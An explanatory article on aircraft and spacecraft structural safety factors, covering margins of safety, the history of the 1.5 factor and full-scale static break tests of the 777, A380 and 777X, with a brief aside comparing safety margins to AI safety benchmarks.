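# Structural safety factors and design margins: safety measured as surplus capability

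## Limit load, ultimate load and margin of safety

Engineers multiply the greatest load they expect a structure to meet by a factor of safety to set the load it must be able to bear. Bridges, cranes, pressure tanks and aircraft are all designed with such a factor. For an airliner it is usually 1.5, so the wing must be able to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

The method compares two quantities in the same units. Capacity is the most that a structure or system can bear or do before it fails. Demand is how much it has to bear or do in service, such as the load on a wing or the difficulty of a task. Structural engineers treat the amount by which capacity exceeds demand as a measure of safety. Aircraft are useful for learning the vocabulary, partly because the law defines the terms and partly because weight matters so much in flight that designers must be precise about spare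 strength.

### The two loads

In the United States, the strength rules for airliners sit in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Three short sections matter most here, and they still read the same in 2026. Section 25.301 defines limit loads as "the maximum loads to be expected in service" and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety. Section 25.303 sets that factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies a different one. (Where 1.5 came from is a story of its own.) Section 25.305 then attaches a different condition to each load:

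- At limit load the structure may bend, but it must show no "detrimental permanent deformation", and the bending may not interfere with safe operation.
- At ultimate load the structure must hold for at least three seconds without failure. The three seconds do not apply when the manufacturer proves strength with a dynamic test that simulates real loading.

The two conditions correspond to metal's yield strength and ultimate strength. Metal returns to its original shape after a moderate load, stays bent after a load beyond its yield strength, and fails beyond its ultimate strength. An airliner that meets a load between limit and ultimate may therefore land with a permanently bent wing and still satisfy the rules, though it will need inspection and perhaps an expensive repair.

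NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines failure to include collapse, excessive deformation and anything else that leaves a structure unable to carry its specified loads or do its job. A strut that buckles has therefore failed, even if it doesn't break.

Everything else in the calculation depends on limit load. *Stressing Structure*, an article in the homebuilders' magazine Kitplanes, explains that the engineer considers every load case that could affect a part, including air loads, landings, engine loads and the pilot's own pull on the controls, and takes the worst. Limit load is therefore a prediction about the conditions in which the airplane will fly, and no amount of care over the metal can make up for a bad prediction. For this reason, Section 25.301 requires manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight,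 unless they can show that their methods are reliable. NASA allows its factors to be used only when limit loads are well defined.

### One part worked through

Take a metal fitting that helps to hold a wing on. Suppose the worst load the engineers expect it to meet is 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. That is its limit load. With a factor of safety of 1.5, the ultimate load is

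100 kN × 1.5 = 150 kN.

Now suppose that the fitting's strength, the most it can bear without failing, is 165 kN. The margin of safety is the strength left over after the factor has done its work:

margin of safety = strength ÷ (limit load × factor of safety) − 1 = 165 ÷ 150 − 1 = +0.10.

The fitting is 10% stronger than it has to be, and its strength is 1.65 times the limit load. Many textbooks call that 1.65 the "factor of safety", which causes a lot of confusion because in aircraft work the term means the required factor of 1.5.

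The same fitting also needs a check for permanent bending. If it begins to bend permanently at 120 kN, and the yield factor is 1.0, as is normal for aircraft, its yield margin is 120 ÷ 100 − 1, or +0.20, so it passes this check as well.

Engineers keep the factor and the margin apart because they come from different people at different times. A regulator or standards body sets the factor before the part exists, and the designer can't adjust it. The margin is calculated at the end, so the same fitting, with a strength of 165 kN, would have a different margin under a different factor. NASA requires an ultimate factor of at least 1.4 for metal structures, which would lower the ultimate load to 140 kN and raise the margin to +0.18. For safety-critical composite structures, it requires 2.0 near joints and changes of thickness. A composite fitting of the same strength would then have an ultimate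 load of 200 kN and a margin of −0.175.

Margins of safety also make a design easier to review. A large spacecraft or airliner has tens of thousands of structural parts, as Zipay, Modlin and Larsen note in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, and each important part gets its own calculation. Often it gets several, because a margin applies to one load condition, one location on the part and one way of failing. An airplane therefore has a long table of margins rather than a single one, and a reviewer can scan the table for negative margins without having to remember which factor applied to each row.

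A fixed factor also makes airplanes comparable. According to Zipay and colleagues, the single factor of 1.5 is meant to hold every copy of every vehicle to the same requirement, with consistent verified strength. But under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the factor that applies after certain system failures depends on the failure's probability.

### Why a margin of zero passes

A structure with a margin of zero still has the reserve strength provided by the safety factor, because the margin calculation already includes that factor. A fitting with a strength of exactly 150 kN has a margin of zero, and it can still carry 50% more than the greatest load anyone expects. NASA accepts a margin of zero, since it requires only that the factored stress not exceed what the material allows. *Margins of Safety*, a satellite specification from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends a margin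 greater than zero, though the difference between zero and slightly above zero has no physical importance.

A part with a negative margin has less reserve than required, but it will not necessarily break in service. With a strength of 145 kN, the fitting would have a margin of −0.03. It would fail the requirement, and an engineer would have to redesign it, but its strength would still be far above its limit load.

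The strength used in the calculation is usually cautious too. Engineers take the low end of what a batch of metal might bear, so real parts tend to fail at a higher load than calculated, as Kitplanes points out. When only typical strengths are available, the magazine recommends multiplying by a further factor of 1.25. If the 165 kN were a typical value, the fitting would have to carry 100 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 187.5 kN, and the margin would drop from +0.10 to −0.12. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of values were used to calculate it.

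### What the reserve covers

Zipay and colleagues say the 1.5 factor is mainly meant to cover unintended loads above the limit and the extra bending that comes with them. It also covers parts made slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it is not meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in the material, or holes drilled in the wrong place, and they consider it luck if the spare strength saves an airplane from one of these.

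Sources disagree on whether the safety factor should cover variation in materials. The European space standard, ECSS (2008), says its factors cover uncertainty in mechanical properties and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort". Part of the disagreement seems to be about where in the calculation the variation is counted. An analyst who starts from a low-end strength has already allowed for variation in the metal and shouldn't allow for it again through the factor, while one who starts from an average strength still has to allow for it somewhere. Both sides rule out using the factor as an excuse for careless work.

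Zipay and colleagues flatly reject some spacecraft engineers' belief that a factor of 2.0 excuses a structure from strength testing. They argue that a large factor can't correct a wrong idea of where the load goes. NASA generally requires larger factors for metal structures that projects propose to leave untested, but it doesn't accept a larger factor by itself as a reason to leave out the test.

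Airliners occasionally need the reserve. In February 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost control after an engine failed over the Pacific. The airplane fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people aboard felt up to five times their normal weight before the captain levelled out. Zipay and colleagues give it as an example of what the extra strength is for. They also list airplanes for which it wasn't enough, including a BOAC Boeing 707 that met a gust load far above its design limit in violent turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, in 1966.

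### Capacity in use and capacity in reserve

People who work on AI safety often advise that a measure of safety should not simply rise with capability. If it does, as some AI safety benchmarks do, ordinary technical progress will look like progress on safety whether or not anything has become safer. The margin of safety looks suspect by that standard because it measures strength, which is a structure's main capability. Making a fitting stronger, with nothing else changed, raises its margin.

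The margin of safety depends on the limit load as well as the fitting's strength, so a stronger fitting can have a smaller margin. Suppose a better alloy doubles the fitting's strength from 165 to 330 kN, and the manufacturer uses it to sell a much heavier airplane, which raises the limit load on the fitting from 100 to 220 kN. The ultimate load is now 330 kN, and the margin falls from +0.10 to zero. The margin can also rise without any change to the fitting. If the operator of the original airplane accepts flight restrictions that reduce the limit load from 100 to 80 kN, the ultimate load falls to 120 kN and the margin rises from +0.10 to about +0.38.

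The margin of safety depends on strength, but it measures only the part left unused after the safety factor is applied. A change to the flight manual can raise or lower the loads an aircraft is allowed to carry, which changes how much strength is unused without altering the structure. Only the unused strength counts toward safety, so someone who knows that capacity has risen, but not how demand has changed, can't tell whether safety has gone up or down.

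Holding capacity in reserve also has a drawback that ordinary capability gains generally don't: the stronger structure is heavier, which leaves less room for fuel and passengers. Zipay and colleagues give a rule of thumb from a study of aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight grows with the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structural weight, and reducing it to 1.25 would save about 10.5%. They argue against cutting the factor because they consider these savings small for the added risk, though airplane makers would still like to save the weight. At the other extreme, Kitplanes notes that a factor of 100 would make a part unbreakable but leave the airplane unable to fly.

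Late changes are even more expensive. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, put the cost of removing weight from an existing design at $10,000 a pound for the Lunar Module and $50,000 a pound for the Space Shuttle. These costs create constant pressure to use any reserve.

Engineers can also add reserve by limiting the loads on a structure. When NASA adopted a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft instead of 1.5, it accepted less spare strength. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers compensated by controlling the loads more tightly. They updated the launch software on the day of launch to suit conditions and restricted how a vehicle could fly on re-entry.

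### Derating

Electronics engineers deliberately use parts well below what they can do, a practice called derating. A capacitor's manufacturer gives it a rated voltage, the most that should ever be applied to it, and the circuit designer stays well below that. The typical guidelines in NASA's *EEE Parts Derating* limit capacitors to 60% of their rated voltage, and relays and connectors to half their rated current. A capacitor rated at 100 volts is therefore used at no more than 60 volts. At 60 volts, the ratio of rating to use is 1.67, almost the same as the fitting's 1.65. The practice is recognizably the same, but the comparison is loose, since the rating is the voltage the manufacturer guarantees and the part may well survive a higher one.

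A wing designer starts from a load and adds strength until the structure can carry it with the required surplus. A circuit designer usually starts from a catalogue part with a fixed capacity and gets the surplus by running the part below that capacity.

Derating also has no physical threshold between pass and fail. A part's failure rate falls steadily as the applied stress drops from 100% of the rating to 80% and then to 60%, so each further reduction gains some reliability and loses some performance. NASA's *Part Electrical Stress Analysis* puts the life of a typical part at full rated stress at about 10,000 hours, a little under 14 months, and reports that halving the stress typically doubles or triples that life. NASA treats derating as mandatory for spacecraft on missions of several years.

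## How 1.5 became the factor of safety for aircraft

The US Army Air Corps made 1.5 the general factor of safety for its airplanes in March 1934, and American civil rules adopted the same number that year. The number came from a decade of flight tests and a change of mind about what the tests meant, not from a derivation. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) gives the fullest account of its origin, relying mostly on the recollections of two engineers who worked on the rules in the 1930s.

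Designers thought about spare strength long before 1.5 became the standard factor. In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine "to sustain about five times my weight", and that he saw no chance of its breaking in the air. His figure can't be compared with 1.5, because it is a multiple of a man's weight, while the modern factor is a multiple of the greatest load expected in flight, which nobody knew in 1900.

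### A factor of 2.0 that nobody enforced

Engineers in the 1920s worked with load factors. An airplane's load factor is the load on its wings divided by its weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in level flight, 2 g in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, and much more in a hard pull-out from a dive. The Army and Navy set design load factors for each type of airplane in three situations: the start of recovery from a dive, the final pull-up, and inverted flight. A fighter with a design load factor of 8.5 g had to hold 8.5 times its weight without breaking. Today that would be called an ultimate load, and the rules set no separate limit load.

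Engineers nevertheless believed that their airplanes had a factor of safety of 2.0. In an Army design manual, A. S. Niles defined the factor as ultimate load divided by maximum probable load and gave 2.0 as the usual minimum. But no rule kept pilots below half the design load. Muller and Schmid suspect that Niles was thinking of ordinary maneuvers rather than the hardest ones an airplane could perform, in which case the 2.0 reflected how gently pilots usually flew.

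Flight tests soon undermined it. Early in the decade, measurements in a JN-4H biplane had suggested that 4.5 g was enough for stunt flying. In 1924 the Army pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a PW-7 fighter at 162.5 mph and recorded 7.8 g, and the airplane's design load factor was only 9% higher, at 8.5 g. The Army raised the figure for fighters to 12 g, but pilots still reached 10.5 g in a Navy F6C-4 and 9 g in a Boeing PW-9, which left ratios of 1.14 and 1.33 between design load and recorded load. This time the Army did not raise the requirement.

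A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification in 1936, later explained that a lower factor had come to seem natural because airplanes were flying at two-thirds of their ultimate load and beyond without apparent harm. This evidence was limited, because surviving 9 g shows that a wing can bear that load but not how much more it could bear. Besides, Zipay and colleagues note that in the early 1920s no rule required anyone to inspect an airplane for permanent bending after a flight near its design load.

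### One set of measurements, two conclusions

In 1930 Richard Rhode of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, reported on the PW-9 flights, the most thorough of their time. The Air Corps wanted to know how much load the wings and tail carried in the most violent maneuvers, so pilots did pull-ups, rolls and dives and flew inverted while instruments recorded the air pressure over the surfaces. The greatest loads on the tail were about two-thirds of its design load.

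Rhode assumed that the design load should be 2.0 times the greatest load in flight. The greatest flight loads were two-thirds of the required design loads, and twice two-thirds is four-thirds, so he concluded that the requirements were too low and needed to rise by a third. Two engineers then reanalyzed the same data for the Air Corps, assuming a factor of 1.5. Two-thirds times 1.5 is one, so the existing requirements looked exactly right, and the measurements seemed to confirm the factor of 1.5.

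Each conclusion depended on the factor its author started from. Muller and Schmid add that the wing loads from these flights would have supported another factor, 1.33. They also note that if 2.0 had been the norm, nobody should have flown the airplane beyond 6 g. Modlin and Zipay agree that engineers of the time could not have justified 1.5 statistically.

By then the Air Corps was already using 1.5 for horizontal tails. Its earlier design loads for them were admittedly arbitrary and too low for many airplanes, so in 1930 it introduced a new method. Engineers calculated the tail load needed to balance the airplane at every angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) without engine power. They adjusted the result for speed and then added 50%, which the Air Corps called the factor of safety for material.

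### The flight envelope

An airplane built to hold 12 g has a factor of safety of 2.0 if its limit is 6 g, 1.5 if its limit is 8 g, and 1.33 if its limit is 9 g. Engineers could not settle the factor until someone fixed the limit, and Muller and Schmid write that it "had limited significance" before the V-G diagram, a chart generally credited to Rhode.

The V-G diagram plots airspeed against load factor, and its boundary encloses every combination of the two that the pilot may fly. This region is the flight envelope. Its top edge is the limit load factor and its right-hand edge is the highest permitted speed. A lower edge limits loads in the opposite direction, as in inverted flight. The left-hand edge is a curve that comes from aerodynamics. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, up to the point where the wing stalls, so

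greatest possible load factor = (airspeed ÷ stalling speed in level flight)².

An airplane that stalls at 60 mph can therefore reach 4 g at 120 mph and 9 g at 180 mph. If its limit is 8 g, it can reach that limit at about 170 mph. Below that speed the wing will stall before the pilot can overload it by pulling back on the stick, but above it only the pilot's restraint keeps the load within the limit. At the speed Doolittle flew, the PW-7's wing could produce at most 8.15 g, so stalling would have narrowly protected an airplane designed for 8.5 g. Faster airplanes could exceed their design loads before stalling.

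The Air Corps still had to set the envelope's upper limit. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the 10.5 g recorded in the F6C-4 would have meant designing fighters for 15.75 g, which its engineers rejected because of the extra weight and lost performance. They kept the existing design load factors and proposed limiting pilots to two-thirds of them. A fighter designed for 12 g would be limited to 8 g, so the hardest pull-ups in the F6C-4 and the PW-9 would both have been outside the new envelope.

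Lowering the factor from 2.0 to 1.5 on such a fighter raised the load engineers would permit from 6 g to 8 g without removing any metal, and it gave pilots a definite limit. F. R. Shanley, an engineer at the Civil Aeronautics Administration, favored 1.5 because it kept the limit loads fairly high. A fighter's limit load is therefore partly a prediction and partly an instruction to the pilot. A Royal Air Force manual, *A.P. 129* (1955), states that the factor is usually 1.5 and that pilots must never use it as an excuse for exceeding the limits.

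The Navy had used a V-G diagram with several safety factors. Its airplanes had to be 1.35 times as strong against breaking as against permanent bending in most conditions, and 1.5 times as strong in a dive. A horizontal tail had to hold 1.5 times its greatest balancing load without permanent bending and twice that load without failing. Epstein compared the two services' requirements for the Air Corps, which decided that one factor for everything would be simpler. It chose 1.5 because the tail rule had set a precedent, and added the requirement to its design handbook in March 1934.

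While writing the 1936 specification, Epstein found that the terms "applied" and "design" loads confused people, so he proposed "limit" and "ultimate" instead. He later called the 1.5 factor "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

### Other countries, other factors

European engineers began separating the expected load from the safety factor before the Americans did, and they chose different factors. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, traces the idea to a French publication of 1911, which suggested a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. In Germany, Hans Reissner proposed 3 in 1912. German rules then moved between 1.8 and 2.0 and settled on 1.8 in 1936. Britain required 2.0 until at least 1936, and in 1944 Montagnon was still arguing for 1.5 in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*. He also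 wanted to redraw the flight envelope to match what airplanes did in practice. This makes sense, since changing the factor or the envelope alters what the other means.

A German airliner with a factor of 1.8 sounds safer than an American one with 1.5. Ebner multiplied the factors by the limit loads and found otherwise. For very large transports, the American rules set a limit of 2.5 g and the German rules a limit of about 2.0 g:

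American: 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g

German: 2.0 × 1.8 = 3.6 g

The American wing had to be 4% stronger, even though the German safety factor was higher. The German rules also let a part fall up to 10% short of the required factor because of manufacturing tolerances, which could reduce the factor from 1.8 to 1.62. Ebner concluded that both the load factors and the safety factors were numbers from experience with hardly any physical meaning. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016) now defines limit and ultimate loads in the same way as the American regulation.

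### The story about aluminum

Many engineers have heard that 1.5 came from aluminum. According to this story, the aluminum alloy used in airplanes broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it started to bend permanently, and the rule-makers copied that ratio. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) repeat a version of the story in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA report, where the ratio of 1.5 belongs to 17ST, the common alloy of 1932.

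It didn't. Zipay and colleagues reproduce strengths from a 1940 design manual for the materials in use at the time, in pounds per square inch:

| Material | Ultimate strength | Yield strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce, in compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| X-4130 steel, thin | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| 24ST aluminum sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
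| 17ST aluminum sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
| 17ST aluminum, clad | 50,000 | 27,000 | 1.85 |

If the Air Corps had copied the ratio of ultimate to yield strength of its usual aluminum alloy, the factor would have been about 1.7. The alloy with a ratio near 1.5, 24ST, was only just coming into use when the Air Corps adopted the factor for whole airplanes, and the tail rule of 1930 came even earlier. According to Epstein, the new alloy's properties supported the decision but did not cause it.

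The coincidence was convenient, though, because a part that is just strong enough for ultimate load, made from a metal whose ultimate strength is exactly 1.5 times its yield strength, begins to bend permanently exactly at limit load. It meets both requirements with no metal to spare. With a ratio of 1.72, the same part would start to bend at 87% of limit load, and the designer would have to thicken it. Shanley thought this should not be given too much weight, because parts under compression often fail by buckling, which has little to do with the ratio, and parts under tension nearly always fail first at their joints.

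In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering center, seriously considered lowering the factor of safety. He mistakenly thought it was the ratio between a material's ultimate and yield strengths, which were closer together in new alloys. He dropped the idea after hearing what the extra strength was meant for.

### What the extra 50% is supposed to cover

He heard that the factor was meant to allow for the many uncertainties in designing an airplane, including fatigue (damage from repeated loads), inaccurate stress analysis and variation in metal thickness. It might also help an airplane hit by shellfire.

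Other engineers have explained the same number quite differently. The pair who reanalyzed the PW-9 data thought the margin was for "possible imperfections of materials, approximations of analysis and general lack of knowledge of loads". As the previous section described, Zipay and colleagues reserve it mainly for loads above the limit. Raju and colleagues, also at NASA, say nearly the opposite, that it covers uncertainty in the analysis but not in the external loads.

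| | Loads above the limit | Errors of analysis | Weaker material | Thinner parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-9 reanalysis | yes | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Wright Field, 1939 | not mentioned | yes | not mentioned | yes |
| Ebner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Raju and colleagues | no | yes | yes, if minor | not mentioned |
| Zipay and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes, within tolerance |

The factor stayed at 1.5 while the reasons given for it changed, so it probably wasn't derived from any of these lists of reasons. Some of the disagreement may be about aims rather than facts. Any extra strength that is present will help with all of these problems, and Zipay and colleagues object only to engineers relying on it.

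They have a good reason to object, which a little arithmetic brings out. Take the fitting from the previous section, with a limit load of 100 kN and an ultimate load of 150 kN, and suppose it can bear exactly 150 kN. Now let a gust push the load 20% over the limit, let the analyst have underestimated the fitting's share of the load by 10%, and let the metal be 10% weaker and the part 5% thinner than assumed. The load is

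100 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 132 kN,

and the strength is

150 × 0.9 × 0.95 = about 128 kN.

If the loads team, the stress analyst and the factory each rely on the same 50% margin to cover their own errors, their combined errors can exceed it and break a fitting that would easily have survived any one of them.

One remedy is to give each uncertainty its own allowance. *A.P. 129* takes a step in this direction. It notes that similar aircraft may differ in strength by up to 20%, and requires the weakest to have the full factor. Sandauer (2017), in *A new look at the problem of safety factor in glider design*, considers it unreasonable for one factor to guard against both high loads and low strength, and proposes handling high loads separately. For missiles, US Air Force engineers similarly replaced a single factor of 1.25 with three smaller ones: 1.05 on speed, 1.15 on maneuvering and 1.10 on the resulting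 loads. Muller and Schmid explain that even a small excess of speed can heat some missiles enough to weaken them, so designing for a higher speed, unlike applying a single factor to the load, steers engineers away from metals that lose strength quickly when hot. The Air Force used the method for a series of small gliders that re-entered the atmosphere, and their flight results supported it.

### How much the strength weighs

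According to the rule of thumb from older aluminum airplanes, structural weight grows with the factor of safety to the power 0.604. If the limit loads stayed the same, a structure with a factor of 2.0 would therefore weigh about 19% more than one with a factor of 1.5. A structure with a factor of 1.5 would weigh about 28% more than one with no reserve (a factor of 1.0), since 1.5 to the power 0.604 is 1.28.

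Raising the factor of safety increases an airplane's weight more slowly than its strength, because much of the weight is in parts that do little to carry the greatest load. Muller and Schmid give the example of a fighter wing weighing about 1,800 pounds. The skins that resist bending, which a new factor would affect most, weigh about 735 pounds. Much of the rest is flaps, actuators and seals.

For newer airplanes, the rule of thumb probably overstates how much weight a higher factor adds. In a 1970s study, engineers designed the same fighter with two factors, and the structure weighed 5,095 pounds at 1.5 and 5,433 pounds at 1.875. That is an increase of 6.6%, compared with 14% under the rule of thumb. Muller and Schmid estimate that reducing this fighter's factor to 1.25 would save about 4% of its structural weight, compared with 10.5% under the rule of thumb, and possibly less after fatigue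 requirements added back some of the metal. *Flight Load Factors* (1941), a US government report for pilots, had already noted that the factor affected a smaller share of an airplane's weight than people might suppose, though still enough to equal a good deal of payload on a large airplane.

Extra structural weight also adds other weight, because a heavier airplane needs more fuel and bigger engines. Each extra pound of structure once added five to ten pounds to the total. By the late 1970s it added about two pounds to a fighter and five to a bomber or transport, so heavy structures had become less of a handicap.

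The factor of 1.875 came from an informal Air Force policy for prototypes. The Air Force normally restricts a new airplane to 80% of its limit load until ground tests have proved its strength, and 1.5 ÷ 0.8 is 1.875. Those tests are too slow and expensive for a single experimental airplane, so its designers use the larger factor from the start, load the finished airplane to 110% of limit load on the ground, and then let pilots fly it to the full limit. The larger factor added about 6.6% to the structural weight of the F-16 fighter prototype. NASA's engineers are right that a large factor can't replace a test, but the Air Force also relied on the ground check, which it compared with strain measurements in flight.

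Using better analysis to save weight can also remove uncounted strength. Crude methods usually err on the heavy side, which makes the structure stronger than the calculations show. Muller and Schmid cite research on building loads in which simplified assumptions led to designs with up to 70% more steel than a rigorous analysis would have required. If engineers use computers to find and remove that steel, the official factor stays the same while the real reserve shrinks. Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann (1987), in *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters*, describe the resulting stalemate over whether to lower the factor. One side argues that it can come down because loads and stresses are now easier to predict. The other replies that designers have already used the better predictions to trim the structure.

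Their solution was to control the load. A naturally unstable fighter can fly only with a computer constantly correcting it, and the same computer can block any maneuver that would exceed the limit. They argued that such a fighter needs less reserve strength for maneuvers, because if the computer fails, the airplane is lost anyway. They kept 1.5 for landings, where the computer can't limit the load, and for gusts, unless the airplane has a system to reduce gust loads.

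### 1.25 for missiles and 1.4 for spacecraft

In 1945 the Air Corps applied the airplane factor of 1.5 to winged missiles, even though missile designers had the clearest case for a smaller factor because missiles carry no people. The Air Force then tried several lower values, sometimes more than one on the same missile, and by 1953 it had informally settled on 1.25.

The Navy preferred to vary the factor with the danger. Its February 1953 draft of a joint specification required 1.5 for any condition that could harm people or the launching airplane, and 1.0, which leaves no reserve against failure, for everything else. The committee writing the specification disputed the factor more than any other item. At one stage the members settled the dispute by leaving the number out and letting each service fill in its own. The version published in 1959 set the factor at 1.25. Muller and Schmid could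 find no clear derivation for that number and describe the way it was chosen as a philosophical sort of trial and error.

The factor of 1.4 began with the booster rocket for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed Air Force glider meant to fly into space. To save weight, engineers let the working stresses come closer to the metal's yield strength. They were also unsure how large pressurized tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, so they used 1.4 against failure and 1.1 against permanent bending. They accepted 1.25 for tanks under pressure alone in liquid-fuel boosters, where the pressure was easier to predict.

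They meant the two factors to be used together and had no plans to use them elsewhere. NASA's programs adopted the 1.4 factor for failure but commonly used 1.0 instead of 1.1 for permanent bending. Under the Dyna-Soar rule, the fitting with a limit load of 100 kN would have had to hold 110 kN without bending permanently. The later practice required only 100 kN, which left no margin against permanent bending, although the fitting still had to hold 140 kN without failing.

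NASA's centers also differed on safety factors. In the early 1990s, engineers from across the agency met to agree on minimum factors, and in 1996 NASA published their consensus, which set 1.4 for metal structures. Zipay and colleagues report that the engineers wanted the same minimum for robotic and crewed spacecraft because going below 1.4 would not have saved enough weight to justify the added risk, even without a crew.

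NASA made up for the smaller reserve partly by controlling the loads on each flight. On the Space Shuttle, it also checked its structural models against measurements taken in flight. When a 1999 calculation gave part of Columbia's vertical tail a negative margin, NASA changed the route to orbit so that the tail would not reach the critical load. The change slightly reduced the chance of launching on a given day, but it gave engineers time to collect more flight data, which led them to revise the loads and lift the restriction.

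Such control has limits. On the Shuttle's third flight, the wind changed between the last weather-balloon measurement and the launch, and one spot on the wing went slightly over its limit load. Inspectors found no damage.

The Shuttle's External Tank, which held the fuel for launch, had factors as low as 1.25 for steady and predictable loads such as weight and constant thrust. The factor for other loads remained 1.4. Where a part carried both kinds, engineers weighted the factors by each kind's share of the load, so a part with 80% steady load needed a factor of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. If less than three-quarters of the load was steady, the full 1.4 applied. This method bases the size of the reserve on how well engineers know the load, which is a better reason for a particular number than most in this history.

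After the loss of Columbia in 2003, Raju and colleagues audited NASA's factors of safety. They found no current waivers for the flight structure of the Shuttle's external tank, although several of its parts had factors below 1.4. The program had written the lower factors into its own requirements, so it needed no waivers, and the paperwork looked better than it might have. Raju and colleagues recommended that NASA record any such reduction as a waiver instead of relaxing the requirement.

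## Breaking a whole airliner: the static tests of the 777, A380 and 777X

Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer usually puts a complete airframe in a test rig and loads it until it carries 1.5 times its limit load or breaks. Engineers call this a static test because they apply the load slowly, unlike the load from a gust. The test lets them compare the airframe's measured strength with its calculated strength.

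Boeing's 777 broke at 1.54 times limit load in 1995, Airbus's A380 at about 1.45 in 2006, and Boeing's 777X at 1.48 in 2019. The A380 missed the requirement, but European and American authorities certified it ten months later without a second test.

### How a static test works

The manufacturer sets aside one of the first airplanes it builds for static testing. Boeing used the second 777 off the assembly line, and a computer-controlled rig applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, according to the company's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. Lift acts on the whole surface of a wing, so the rig pulls at many points at once to imitate it. Sensors record how much each part of the structure stretches or shortens. For the A350, Airbus used more than ten thousand measurement channels, as AviTrader reported, and compared the readings with the computer models used in the design.

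Engineers then choose a load case, a particular combination of forces on the wings, fuselage and tail. The 777X broke in a case that simulated a maneuver at 3.75 g, the ultimate load for a large airliner under American rules. During such a maneuver, lift bends the wings upward while the weight of the nose and tail bends both ends of the fuselage downward, which squeezes the belly lengthwise.

An airframe has many more critical load cases than engineers can test. The A380 broke in the last of only about 12 static tests, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus A380 Wing Ruptures In Ultimate Load Assessment*. Ultimate load often bends a structure permanently, so engineers can't keep applying it to the same specimen. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guide for manufacturers, allows engineers to combine cases so that each part of the airframe carries its own worst load. The combined loads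 need not match any moment in a real flight.

Engineers first raise the load to the limit. At this stage they look for permanent bending and check that the moving parts still work. Flight International reported that in one limit-load test of the A380, Airbus held the wings bent for about 45 minutes while engineers worked the spoilers and ailerons, the hinged panels that help control the airplane.

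Engineers raise the force in steps towards ultimate load and watch for readings that differ from the prediction. When Boeing tested a 787 wing box, the main beam inside a wing, it raised the load in steps of 10% of limit load up to 130%, then increased it steadily until the box broke, according to FlightGlobal. In a whole-airframe test, the structure has to hold 1.5 times limit load for three seconds.

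After those three seconds the manufacturer can stop the test or keep increasing the load. Boeing loaded the 777 until it broke but stopped at 1.5 times limit load with the complete 787, partly because breaking composite wings can release harmful fibers into the air. Stopping there shows that the structure can bear at least that load, but measuring its full strength requires breaking it.

Holding the load isn't enough to pass the test. When the 787 reached 1.5 times its limit load in March 2010, Boeing announced that it needed more analysis before the test "can be deemed a success". Its engineers still had to find out whether the structure had carried the load as they expected.

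### What the law accepts as proof

Section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, requires proof of strength for every critical load case. It accepts analysis alone if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer must test to loads "sufficient to verify structural behavior" up to ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, which proposed the word "sufficient", explained that the test load could in some cases be lower than ultimate. News reports on these tests often overstate the rule by saying that it requires a manufacturer to load the airplane to 1.5 times limit load.

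The amount of testing needed depends on how new the structure is. If a manufacturer makes an existing airplane heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and layout, the FAA may accept the old tests and a revised analysis. A new kind of structure normally needs new tests to limit and ultimate load.

Even then, most of the evidence comes from analysis, because testing every load case would be impractical. Engineers use finite element models, which divide a structure into many small pieces and calculate how the load passes between them. For complex modern structures, the FAA considers these models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. Mark Jenks, who led the 787's development, told Hoversten that certification rests on "analysis supported by test". Breaking an airliner is therefore mainly a way to check the calculations that engineers must rely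 on for the load cases they didn't test.

A manufacturer may also rely on tests alone, but then it may have to allow for the chance that its specimen is made of unusually good metal. For metal flight structure with a single load path, where nothing else can take over if one part fails, the FAA suggests raising the test loads by a factor of 1.15. The specimen then has to hold

1.5 × 1.15 = 1.725 times limit load.

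Structure with several load paths needs no such correction.

### The three breaks

The 777's wings broke at 154% of limit load, just above the 150% required to pass, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*.

The A380 test took place in Toulouse in February 2006. The wings had already held limit load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked simultaneously between the engines on the way to ultimate load, when the tips were more than 24 feet above their normal position. Airbus's engineering chief, Alain Garcia, placed the rupture between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* gives the figure as 1.45, which is 3.3% short of the 1.5 target.

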